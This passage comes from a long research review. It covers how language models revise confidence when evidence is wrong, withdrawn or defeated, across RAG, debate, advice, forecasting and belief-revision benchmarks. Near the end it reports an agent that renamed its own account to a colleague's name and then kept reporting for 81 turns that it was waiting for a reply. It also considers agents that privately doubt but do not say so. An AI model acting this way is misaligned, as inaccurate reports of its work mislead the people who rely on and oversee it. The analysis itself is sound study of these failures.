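The models did worst when the prompt contained only the incorrect document. Their accuracy was about half of what they achieved with no document, and their confidence was slightly worse than chance at identifying errors. But these prompts included an instruction to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge". A model that gave a wrong answer because the document was wrong had followed that instruction, so its high confidence partly reflects what the document said rather than what the model would otherwise treat as true.

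Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found similar behavior on questions that need a written answer. They took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had another model rewrite the passages to include plausible falsehoods. Three open models then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the true passage and 15 with the false one. With the false passages, the models answered many of the questions wrong almost every time.

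Zhou and colleagues looked closely at questions that a model usually got right without a passage and usually got wrong with a false one. A reasoner in this position has two conflicting sources, its own knowledge and the passage, and should normally end up less certain than before. The researchers report that epistemic uncertainty stayed low. Their measure is

K / Σ (a_k + 1)

where a_k are the K highest raw scores that the model computes for possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. This is weak evidence about confidence, because the measure depends on how large the scores are and not on how far apart they are. With two possible tokens, scores of 9 and 9 mean a probability of 50% each and give an uncertainty of 0.10. Scores of 9 and 1 mean near certainty but give a higher uncertainty, 0.17. The researchers also averaged only the most certain tokens in each answer, and even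 a doubtful sentence contains some words that are easy to predict.

A model can also be right to accept a passage that contradicts its training. Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was, and it answered "Joe Biden", which was out of date. When the prompt falsely stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model gave that name without expressing any doubt. Some deference was reasonable, because a model whose knowledge ends at a fixed date is likely to be wrong about who holds office now, but the unfamiliar name was a reason for doubt.

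### Deciding when not to answer

A system that can't trust its confidence might still use other signs to decide when to abstain. Han and colleagues propose a conflict-aware abstention score:

score = (1 − α) × c − α × r

Here c is the model's confidence and r is the estimated probability that the answer is *confidently wrong*, meaning wrong with a confidence above 70%. The weight α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The system ranks all answers by score, gives those at the top and abstains on the rest. For example, an answer with 95% confidence and a 60% risk of being confidently wrong scores 0.175, while one with 75% confidence and a 10% risk scores 0.325, so the system ranks the less confident answer higher.

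A detector, a simple statistical model, estimates r from the language model's confidence and numerical summaries of the question and documents. The researchers trained it on 80% of the questions, where they knew which answers were wrong, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the score added over ranking by confidence alone.

| Share of questions answered | Incorrect document only | Incorrect document first, then correct |
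|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| 25% | 33.4 | 14.4 |

When models were given only an incorrect document, using their confidence to choose which questions to answer gave lower accuracy than answering all of them, which left plenty of room for improvement. When Llama-3.1-8B answered about a quarter of these questions, using the score raised its accuracy from 30% to 64%. The answers were still far from safe to rely on, since more than a third were wrong.

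The gains also depend on information that a deployed system would lack. Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each condition, using labeled errors from that condition. A developer would need to know in advance that the retrieved document was wrong, or that the wrong one came first. The researchers also tried training a detector on drops in confidence instead of labeled errors. In both conditions, it was worse than confidence alone at identifying wrong answers. They call r a conflict score, but it predicts errors rather than conflict. Its largest gains came when the prompt held only one document, so nothing else in the prompt could conflict with it.

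### Debates in which both sides expect to win

A model in a debate faces a different kind of conflict, because it writes half of the arguments itself. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debated six policy motions. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one it privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. The first 60 debates were between different models. In three further sets of 60, each model debated a copy of itself and was told so in the prompt.

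Exactly one side wins a debate, so calibrated bets must average 50% across all debaters at every stage. A debater can reasonably raise its bet when its opponent argues badly, but the average should stay at 50%. The averages rose in all four sets.

| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Both sides above 50% at the end | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 73% | 78% | 83% | 100% | 61.7% |
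| Copies of one model | 64% | 69% | 75% | 95.0% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the odds were even | 50% | 56% | 57% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Copies, with public bets | 64% | 69% | 74% | 93.3% | 33.3% |

Prasad and Nguyen use the figure 61.7% for two different results. The table shows it as the share of debates between different models in which both sides ended above 75%. They also give it as the share of all 240 debates in which both sides ended above 50%, but this leaves out debates in which one side ended between 51% and 75% and the other ended higher. Their detailed results add up to 87.5% for this second share.

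The paper goes slightly too far in calling it logically impossible for both sides to be so confident, because each side has its own latest speech but not its opponent's when it bets. If every speech is equally likely to be strong or weak, the stronger one wins, and a coin toss decides ties, then a debater with a strong speech should bet 75%. Both sides would do so in a quarter of debates, but both would have weak speeches and bet 25% just as often, which keeps the average at 50%. Differences in information therefore can't explain an average of 83%, or why none of the debates between different models ended with both sides at 50% or below.

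Telling the models that they had exactly a 50% chance removed most of the overconfidence. The average bet still rose by seven points, but about half of that increase came from two models that had started below 50%. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rose from 36% to 54%, which is closer to the correct 50%. Two others, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, started and finished at about 50%.

### Whether a bet on winning measures belief

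The debate experiment shows how the models judged their own performance, but not how opposing arguments changed their view of the subject, because it never asked them how likely the motion was to be true or wise. A model could expect to win the debate without believing the motion, just as a lawyer can think a client is guilty and still expect an acquittal.

The prompts may also have encouraged high bets. The outline for each rebuttal had sections titled "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win", so the model had to argue for its own victory just before it bet.

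The betting rules are another problem. Prasad and Nguyen asked for a number that represented the chance of winning, but the rules they describe don't reward an honest one. Each side starts with 100 tokens. The winner receives its own bet and its opponent's, and the loser forfeits its bet. If receiving its own bet only means getting the stake back, a larger bet can never win more, so the best bet is zero. If the winner gets that amount on top of its stake, with a chance of winning p, a bet b and an opponent's bet o, the expected gain is

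p × (b + o) − (1 − p) × b = (2p − 1) × b + p × o

which means that any debater with a better than even chance should bet everything. A logarithmic reward, like the forecaster's in the discussion of Good's theorem, would have made the honest probability the best report.

At least one model reasoned this way when debating a copy of itself, writing that its opponent would surely bet high and that it should therefore bet the maximum. But such cases seem too rare to explain the main result. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare the bets with the models' private written reasoning. In debates between different models, it judged that the two agreed in 94% of cases and that the bet was too high in only 3%. In debates between copies, it judged the bet too high in 10% to 12% of cases.

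People show a similar bias. In a study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep, US college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. Their estimates varied far more than the models' opening bets, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8.

The bets can't be compared with the real results because there was no reliable verdict. The researchers tried a jury of six AI judges, which was unanimous in only 38% of debates and chose the side opposing the motion 72% of the time. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may behave differently.

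Confidence rose less when the prompt asked a model debating its copy to consider why its opponent could win. The average bet went from 67% to 70%, instead of from 64% to 75%. Telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled had a smaller effect, and the average bet rose from 64% to 71%.

### Advice that contradicts an earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied contrary evidence in a setting where they could calculate the right response. Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. It chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each, rescaled to match its accuracy. In a second prompt, they gave it the answer of an invented adviser, described as another model, and the adviser's stated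 accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. The researchers also varied whether the prompt showed Gemma's first answer or hid it.

Suppose the model gives its first answer 80% and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the first answer should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

Advice that agrees with Gemma's answer should raise its confidence to 90%. Seeing its own answer again should not change its confidence, because Gemma had answered immediately and the answer contained no evidence beyond what was in the question.

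The table shows how far Gemma's confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement lowered its confidence in that answer 2.6 times as much as it should have on average, while agreement had nearly the right effect. An ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser is more reliable than its own first answer, so if the adviser was right 60% of the time, it would switch when its confidence was below 60%. Gemma usually switched whenever its confidence was below 92%. Even when the prompt said that the adviser was no better than chance, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77%.

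An experiment that measured only uncertainty could miss this error. In the example above, confidence should fall by 17 points, from 80% to 63%. If it fell 2.6 times as far, it would reach about 37%. Entropy is 0.95 bits at both 63% and 37%, so the model would be exactly as uncertain as it should be but would favor the wrong answer.

When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 39% of cases if its first answer was shown, compared with 85% if that answer was hidden. Without advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence rose by about 21 points with no new evidence to justify the increase.

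Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Gemma wasn't just copying, because it corrected about three-quarters of the wrong answers to easy questions that they presented as its own. It also wasn't favoring text in the prompt over knowledge from training, because the effect was about as strong with fictional cities, for which all the information was in the prompt.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. An ideal reasoner would do the reverse, because another model's answer is new evidence if its errors are at least partly independent, while one's own earlier answer to the same question normally isn't. One exception is an answer that came from long reasoning no longer in the input, but Gemma had done no such reasoning.

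GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. GPT-4o overreacted to disagreement too, but the researchers couldn't check this for o1-preview because they had no access to its probabilities. One small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

These results may help explain why debaters became more confident. A debater always has its own earlier speeches in its input, and the boost Gemma got from seeing its own answer slightly outweighed its overreaction to disagreement. The two cases match only partly, because disagreement still lowered Gemma's confidence, though by less than it should have, while the debaters' confidence rose. Debaters also write new arguments for their side in every round, which Gemma never did. Attributing a debater's earlier speeches to another model could separate these causes, but neither study did so.

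The hidden condition resembles Han and colleagues' test, in which the models also had no earlier answer in view. In that test, a single incorrect document often led a model to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right. The same model could therefore give too much weight to conflicting evidence at the start of a conversation and too little later in a long one.

### Forecasts when news arrives

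Outside the laboratory, evidence rarely comes with a stated accuracy. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and can revise their estimates at any time. Each of the 1,613 cases paired a question with a news article, and the models made one forecast without the article and another with it. The study treated the change in the website's combined forecast as the correct response, rather than using the final outcome, because a 10% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens.

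Each change could be up, down or neither, so choosing at random would match the crowd 33% of the time. The models matched it in only 21% to 35% of cases, although the paper says they often got the direction right. On average, the news also moved every model's forecast further from the crowd's.

Part of this poor result comes from the method. In one version of the test, the models rated an event's likelihood on a scale from 1 to 10, but even the smallest change in the crowd's forecast counted as a move. A model could not report a rise from 60% to 65%, and would count as wrong for staying at 6. When the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the two largest models matched the crowd 47% and 49% of the time.

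The crowd is also an imperfect standard. The researchers chose each article by its similarity to a comment on the website, so the article may not be what moved the forecast. The forecasters had probably read other news too. In some cases the article alone may not have justified any change.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models react too weakly, but their measure of size doesn't establish this. They use the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, which grows whether the model changes too much or too little. They also rescale the crowd's forecasts so that complete certainty about the outcome counts as 73%, which makes the sizes of the changes hard to compare.

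The two larger reasoning models matched the crowd less often when they received all of the articles up to a given date instead of only the latest. Their match rates fell from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30%, and they more often reported a change when the crowd's forecast had stayed the same. A forecaster who already has the earlier articles should respond only to what the latest one adds, but these models may have counted several reports of the same development as separate evidence.

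### How far scientific findings move a model

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested two much stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the open model Qwen3-30B. The benchmark has 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as the claim that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from an experiment that directly tested the hypothesis, and the model doesn't see that experiment's result.

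This design allows a better standard than a crowd's opinion. If a model's updates are the right size, then hypotheses whose odds it multiplies by ten should turn out to have ten times the odds of being true, compared with hypotheses that started at the same probability and hardly moved. The researchers measured the relationship on a logarithmic scale:

change in actual log-odds = β × change in the model's log-odds

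A β of 1 means that updates are the right size on average. If it is below 1, the model overreacts.

Every model overreacted, meaning its β was below 1. Qwen3-30B, answering without reasoning, had a β of 0.13. When a model with that β moves from 50% to 91%, the evidence on average justifies a move to only 57%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had values closer to 1. Igoe and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen3-30B, called Ibis0, to state accurate probabilities. The best β among these was 0.89, which means that when the model moves from 50% to 91%, the evidence on average justifies a move to 89%.

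On average, the models raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after contrary results, and changed them little after inconclusive ones. With more evidence, every model gave a higher probability to the correct answer.

Even so, the stated probabilities were poor as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if not). Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly better than that, although both usually ranked true hypotheses above false ones. The main problem was that their probabilities were too low overall, given that half of the hypotheses were true. Low probabilities may be sensible in ordinary biology, where most such hypotheses are probably false. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat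 but made them worse at ranking.

A model can therefore start with a probability that is too low and still change it too much after each result. A model that forecasts well may also update by the wrong amount. The version of Ibis0 with the best Brier score, 0.177, had a β of only 0.41.

Igoe and colleagues also tested how models combine conflicting results by showing them a supporting result and a contrary one, first separately and then together. Measured as a change in odds, the effect of the pair should equal the product of the separate effects. For Qwen3-30B without reasoning, the pair's effect differed from that product by a factor of almost six on average. Training reduced this to less than 1.3 in the two versions of Ibis0 that state their probabilities in words. Earlier results also counted for more than later ones, and reasoning before answering reduced this bias.

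Some of the errors came from misjudging how relevant the evidence was. In the drug experiments, all the models gave too little weight to results for other drugs that work in the same way, compared with a ranking by expert biologists. Claude Opus 5 responded more strongly to broad summaries across all genes than to specific measurements. A model that misjudges relevance may become less certain after a contrary result that has little to do with the hypothesis, or stay confident after one that bears on it directly.

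The finding that models overreact seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, but the two studies used different models, evidence and standards of correctness. Igoe and colleagues' evidence about the size of updates is stronger because it uses actual results. However, it comes from short, structured summaries of experiments, and the researchers work for Edison Scientific, which developed Ibis0.

Another test measured how well models choose the next experiment. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when a prompt asked it to pick one. It did better when a program used its probabilities to calculate which experiment would reduce entropy most on average. The first experiment chosen this way reduced entropy by 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 when any model picked directly. But this comparison favors the method, because it relies on Ibis0's probabilities and a version of Ibis0 also measured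 the reduction. Belief in the correct answer rose only slightly faster with this method than when Claude Opus 5 was asked to choose.

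## Experiments with withdrawn and weakened evidence

Withdrawing a claim, as the laboratory did when it called the doctor, is different from asserting its opposite. Suppose a customer knows that a shop's sign is lit exactly when the shop is open, and a friend reports that the sign is lit. If the friend then says "The sign is off now", the customer should conclude that the shop is closed. If the friend instead says "Ignore that, I was looking at another shop", the customer no longer knows whether the shop is open. A withdrawal may also leave the conclusion unchanged when there is other evidence for it. If someone inside the shop has also just answered the phone, the customer should still believe that it is open.

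Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published a formal theory of belief change in 1985, distinguished contraction, which removes a belief, from revision, which adds a new belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) describes a related distinction that the philosopher John Pollock drew between two kinds of counterevidence. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the connection between a reason and the conclusion, as when we learn that a witness to an accident was guessing.

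### Programs that record their reasons

Early AI researchers built programs called truth maintenance systems to handle withdrawn premises. *PACMI* (2026) explains that the version Jon Doyle published in 1979 stores the justifications for each belief. A justification is a list of premises that together support a conclusion. The program keeps a conclusion as long as every premise in at least one of its justifications still stands. When a user withdraws a premise, the program finds the justifications that relied on it, marks any conclusion left without a justification as unsupported, and then checks whatever depended on that conclusion.

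In the shop example, "the shop is open" has two justifications, the sign and the phone call. Withdrawing the sign leaves the phone call, so the conclusion stands. Withdrawing both leaves the conclusion unsupported, though it may still be true. If the customer had also concluded that they could buy milk there today, the program would mark that as unsupported too. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stores the sets of assumptions under which each conclusion holds, so it can track several possible situations at once.

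These programs work only if someone supplies the justifications, and they treat each one as either good or worthless. Researchers have recently applied the same idea to the stored notes of AI agents. *PACMI* withdraws notes whose basis has failed, but its benchmark supplies the links between notes. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a language model extracts the reasons from dialogue.

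An ordinary language model has no such record. The withdrawn statement and the model's earlier answer both stay in its input. To respond correctly, the model has to identify the withdrawn statement, ignore it, and answer again from everything else.

### Ten models after a withdrawal

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read a message that withdrew some of the evidence, and answered the same question again.

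In the simplest task, the model chooses one of three candidates. The rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the model should choose B. The next message withdraws the statement that B has priority, but the answer is still B because B has the highest score. In a paired version, A and B swap scores, so the withdrawal should change the answer from B to A.

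Almost every first answer was correct. After the withdrawal, the models averaged 93.1% accuracy when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. A model that always rejected its first choice and picked the better of the other two candidates would score 100% and 0%. OLMo-3-7B came close to this, with 98.9% and 0.2%. Qwen3-32B scored 100% and 97.8%, so the averages don't show how much the models differed.

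In one problem, candidate S had priority and the highest score, 837. After the message withdrew S's priority, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B stated the rule correctly in their explanations but chose X, saying its score of 774 was the highest. They had treated the loss of priority as if it disqualified S.

This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 12B kept an answer it could see. In that experiment, however, an adviser only disagreed with the answer. Here the user withdraws the reason for the answer and asks the question again, which may suggest that the answer was wrong.

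Park and colleagues adapted three other tasks from existing benchmarks. In bAbI, the model reads reports of people's movements and says where someone is. If the reports say that Mary went to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the second report changes the correct answer from the garden to the kitchen. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the model says whether a statement is true, false or unknown given certain facts and rules. For example, suppose that Anne is blue and kind, that blue people are quiet, and that kind people are quiet. If the user withdraws "Anne is blue", it still follows that Anne is quiet. If the user also withdraws "Anne is kind", the answer becomes "unknown".

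The table shows average accuracy in percent. The models gave their second answer either directly or after writing a brief reason.

| Task | First answer | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reason | Should change, direct | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
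| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

When the models answered directly, the more common error in every task except bAbI was to drop a conclusion that the remaining evidence still supported. Having the models write a brief reason raised accuracy in these cases by 13 to 28 percentage points, but they still made many errors.

The high score on FOLIO cases where the answer became "unknown" doesn't show that the models responded to the withdrawal of evidence. A model that always answered "unknown" would get all of these cases right and all the cases with unchanged answers wrong. Qwen3-4B, for instance, answered only 41.4% of the original questions correctly, but got 91.0% of the changed cases right and 35.6% of the unchanged ones. The FOLIO test also uses variations on only 24 original problems.

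On ProofWriter, the models often failed to answer "unknown" when they should have. In one example, Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement could no longer be derived but then answered "false", treating the loss of support for the statement as evidence against it.

Models can also keep a conclusion for too long. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) tested four small models on problems where removing a supporting fact made "uncertain" the right answer. Qwen3-4B never gave that answer, while Phi-4-mini did so two-thirds of the time. Qwen3-0.6B was always right, but only because it answered "uncertain" to every revised question. The test gave each model only 20 or 30 problems, counting all types, so these rates are rough. But Qwen3-4B also did poorly in Park and colleagues' much larger test, where it was right in only 15.4% of the ProofWriter cases where the answer became "unknown".

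### Instructions and training

Park and colleagues then tried to improve five of the models. In one approach, they added an instruction, such as "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported". In another, they trained a small adapter on 500 to 1,000 examples with the correct second answers. The table shows direct accuracy, in percent, on cases where the answer should stay the same.

| Task | No help | Told to use the remaining evidence | Trained on candidate selection | Trained on the same task |
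|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | 54.9 | 63.5 | – | 99.4 |
| bAbI | 68.1 | 71.1 | 74.0 | 99.6 |
| FOLIO | 20.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 56.7 |
| ProofWriter | 24.2 | 26.4 | 26.2 | 77.4 |

The instruction raised accuracy by 3.2 points on average. General reminders to be careful raised it by 1.4 points, so the specific advice about remaining evidence added little. The models' errors therefore don't seem to come mainly from misunderstanding what the user wanted.

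Training on the same task worked much better. Average accuracy also rose when the answer should change, from 49% to 82% on ProofWriter and from 55% to nearly 100% on bAbI, so the models had not simply learned to repeat their first answer. But a model trained on candidate selection improved only slightly on the other tasks. It may have learned the patterns of one task instead of a general method for checking what the remaining evidence supports.

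### New facts that defeat a conclusion

A new fact can also weaken old evidence that no one has withdrawn. Knowing that Tweety is a bird gives us good reason to think that Tweety can fly, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Reasoning is called defeasible when later information can defeat its conclusions.

For *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) wrote a program that generates conversations of this kind. The program builds a network of rules and facts about things with made-up names, so that models can't rely on what they learned in training. It states background facts and asks a question, then reveals one new fact at a time and repeats the question after each. An algorithm uses the network to work out whether the correct answer is now "yes", "no" or "unknown".

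Some conversations use chains of general rules, such as "red objects are generally cubic". Others use hierarchies, in which each category inherits properties from the one above unless a fact blocks them. A new fact may support the conclusion, defeat it or be irrelevant to it. In some conversations two experts disagree, and the model is told from the start which one is more reliable. The main test has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. The researchers ran it on nine models, one of them both with and without reasoning.

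In branching hierarchies, Sadhu and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to the correct answer with the probability it had given at the start of the conversation. In five of the models, this probability fell as the number of links between the new fact and the question grew. It fell by about 7 percentage points per extra link for Llama-3.1-8B and about 6 for Gemma-4-31B, while GPT-5.1 showed no such drop. The answer follows from the network however long the chain is, so a perfect reasoner would stay certain. Lower confidence could still be sensible for a model that makes more mistakes on long chains, but in the harder conversations all five models also had worse Brier scores on longer chains, which means their probabilities became less accurate overall.

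Sadhu and colleagues also define the entropy of a model's answer probabilities, but their results concern the probability of the correct answer. When that probability falls, we can't tell whether the model moved toward "unknown" or toward the opposite answer.

Facts about a different branch of the hierarchy should change nothing. In the easier conversations, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer after 36% of these irrelevant facts, and Llama-3.1-70B after 15%. The other models did so less than 6% of the time, and GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B less than 1%. Gemma-4-E4B rarely switched but was wrong more than half the time, so a low rate doesn't always mean that a model understood the hierarchy.

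The researchers also report that irrelevant facts shifted some models' confidence as much as relevant ones did, but their measure can't establish this. It compares the probability of the correct answer with its value at the start of the conversation, so a shift caused by an earlier relevant fact still counts after a later irrelevant one. And if a relevant fact changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no", the measure shows no change when a model moves from 100% "yes" to 100% "no".

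### Whether the models show confirmation bias

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models have a confirmation bias, meaning they accept evidence for what they already believe and resist evidence against it. The researchers took cases in which a model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after a defeating one. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

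| Model | Rule chains, supporting | Rule chains, defeating | Hierarchies, supporting | Hierarchies, defeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 95.8 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 91.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

The gaps are large, and reasoning almost removes them in Qwen3-32B. But confirmation bias is only one possible cause. To be correct, a model that has answered "yes" must repeat its answer after a supporting fact and change it after a defeating fact. A model that always repeated its last answer would show the largest possible gap without treating the two kinds of evidence differently. The comparison also leaves out cases where a model has answered "no" and then reads a supporting fact, so we can't distinguish reluctance to change from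 a preference for "yes".

The scoring is also a problem, because it requires the answer to change from "yes" to "no" when a defeating fact is added. Suppose that red objects are generally cubic and cubic objects are generally heavy. If a red object turns out not to be cubic, we lose our reason to think it is heavy, but we have no evidence that it is light. "Unknown" would be a reasonable answer, but the scoring would count it as an error.

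This may explain some of GPT-5-mini's low accuracy on rule chains. When asked what effect a defeating fact had, the model correctly answered 95% of the time that the fact weakened the conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model recognizes the effect of the evidence but keeps answering "yes". Yet when the correct answer changed between the start and end of a series of facts, GPT-5-mini wrongly kept its first answer only 2% of the time. It may often have switched to "unknown" instead.

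The order of the questions also mattered. The models normally gave their answer before describing the effect of the new fact. When the researchers reversed this order for six models, the share of defeating facts that Gemma-4-31B recognized as weakening the conclusion fell from 97% to 26%. The accuracy gap between supporting and defeating facts stayed about the same or grew in all six models.

### Other tests of defeasible reasoning

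*Belief Revision* (2024) introduced an earlier test, Belief-R, which adds a premise that may call a conclusion into question. Suppose a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and she has one, so we can conclude that she will study late. The new premise is that she will study late if the library stays open, which is a reminder that it might close.

In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 formal problems. Facts in these problems can attack a premise, the step from premise to conclusion, or the conclusion itself. A program calculates which claims survive, and some end up undecided, for example because two equally strong arguments defeat each other. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems completely, but when asked to identify exactly where the support for a claim had failed, it gave a complete answer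 only 57.5% of the time. When judging the status of several claims, models tended to make more errors on the undecided ones.

Training on similar problems raised Qwen3.5-4B's success rate from 20.4% to 53.3%. But its score on Belief-R stayed at about 50%, and it almost never revised a conclusion when it should have, either before or after training. Like Park and colleagues' results, this suggests that a model can become much better at one kind of belief revision without improving at another.

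### Losing confidence without changing the answer

Most of these tests score only the answer, which can stay the same when confidence should fall. Suppose two independent witnesses, each right 90% of the time, say that a traffic light was red, and red and green were equally likely beforehand. The probability of red is then 98.8%. If one witness turns out to have guessed, that probability should fall to 90%, and entropy should rise from 0.10 to 0.47 bits. A model that stayed at 98.8% and one that fell to 51% would both still answer "red", so an accuracy test would mark both correct.

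Several tests include questions that models should answer with "I don't know", but the models never had the missing evidence. *AbstentionBench* (2025), for example, removes the information needed to answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the evidence for 300 claims with material about other claims. A model with 9 billion weights still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and one with 27 billion weights did so on 21. Many of these verdicts were correct, so the models may have used knowledge from training.

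A stricter test would compare a model that never saw a piece of evidence with the same model after it read the evidence and then saw it withdrawn. If the withdrawal carries no other information, the model's probabilities should be the same in both cases, and any difference would measure how much the withdrawn evidence still influences it.

### When a source turns out to be unreliable

Some experiments tell a model how reliable a source is. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), the model's stated confidence did not differ significantly between reliable and unreliable evidence. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test with an exact standard. The model answers a question with four options and learns which one a predictor chose. The predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its choice should multiply the odds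 of that option, compared with each of the others, by

3r / (1 − r)

A predictor that is right 70% of the time should multiply the odds by seven. One that is right 25% of the time should leave them unchanged, because it does no better than chance.

In both experiments, the model learns how reliable the source is before it answers, but the doctor whose laboratory mixed up the samples learned of the problem only after forming a belief. To test the doctor's situation, researchers could tell the model that the predictor is right 70% of the time, record the model's probabilities, and then reveal that the predictor had been guessing. The probabilities should return to what they were before the model saw the predictor's choice. There appears to be no published test of this kind.

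Related work suggests that a model may not fully discard such evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports that Kapetanovic and colleagues gave earlier scores to language models that were grading answers. The models' own scores moved toward the earlier ones, and telling the models to disregard those scores did not remove the effect. But the paper also cites a study in which models often ignored a wrong reference answer, so the influence depends on the task.

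Outside an experiment, a model may have no information that a source is unreliable. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They wrongly classified articles as retracted only 28 times in a test of 34,070 sound articles. Unless they had web access or the prompt mentioned the retraction, these models would usually have no reason to lower their confidence in a retracted finding.

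## Observations of AI agents that meet contrary evidence

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave a model some evidence and then asked about it. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again. But a result that contradicts one of the agent's beliefs may arrive in the middle of other work, and nobody asks the agent whether it still holds that belief.

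*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trajectory, the full record of a run, from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the directory. It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Evidence of the mistake appeared in the log twice.

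An agent in this position may not notice the evidence, or may notice it and stay just as certain that Alex has the message. It may also become less certain without saying so, which misleads anyone who relies on its reports. A trajectory contains text and actions but no probabilities, so it often can't show which of these happened. To find out, a researcher could copy the run at the point where the evidence appeared and ask the agent how likely it is that Alex received the message, then ask the same question in a second copy without the evidence. Equal probabilities would mean that the evidence had no effect. If the probability was lower with the evidence but the agent's reports stayed the same, the agent had doubts and didn't report them.

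### What failed runs can show

Reading failed runs can show where an error began, what evidence was available and what the agents did next, but not how often agents ignore evidence, because the successful runs are missing. For example, contrary evidence might appear in 1,000 runs. In 900 of them, the agents use it and complete the task. The other 100 fail, and in 90 of those the agents ignore the evidence. Someone who reads only the failures will find that agents ignored the evidence in 90% of them, although the rate across all 1,000 runs is 9%.

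The reader also knows what the error was, which makes it easy to pick out the line that pointed to it. The agent met that line among many others, some of which may have hinted at problems that didn't exist. A fairer test would mix successful and failed runs and hide the outcome from the reader.

### Evidence in 95 failed runs

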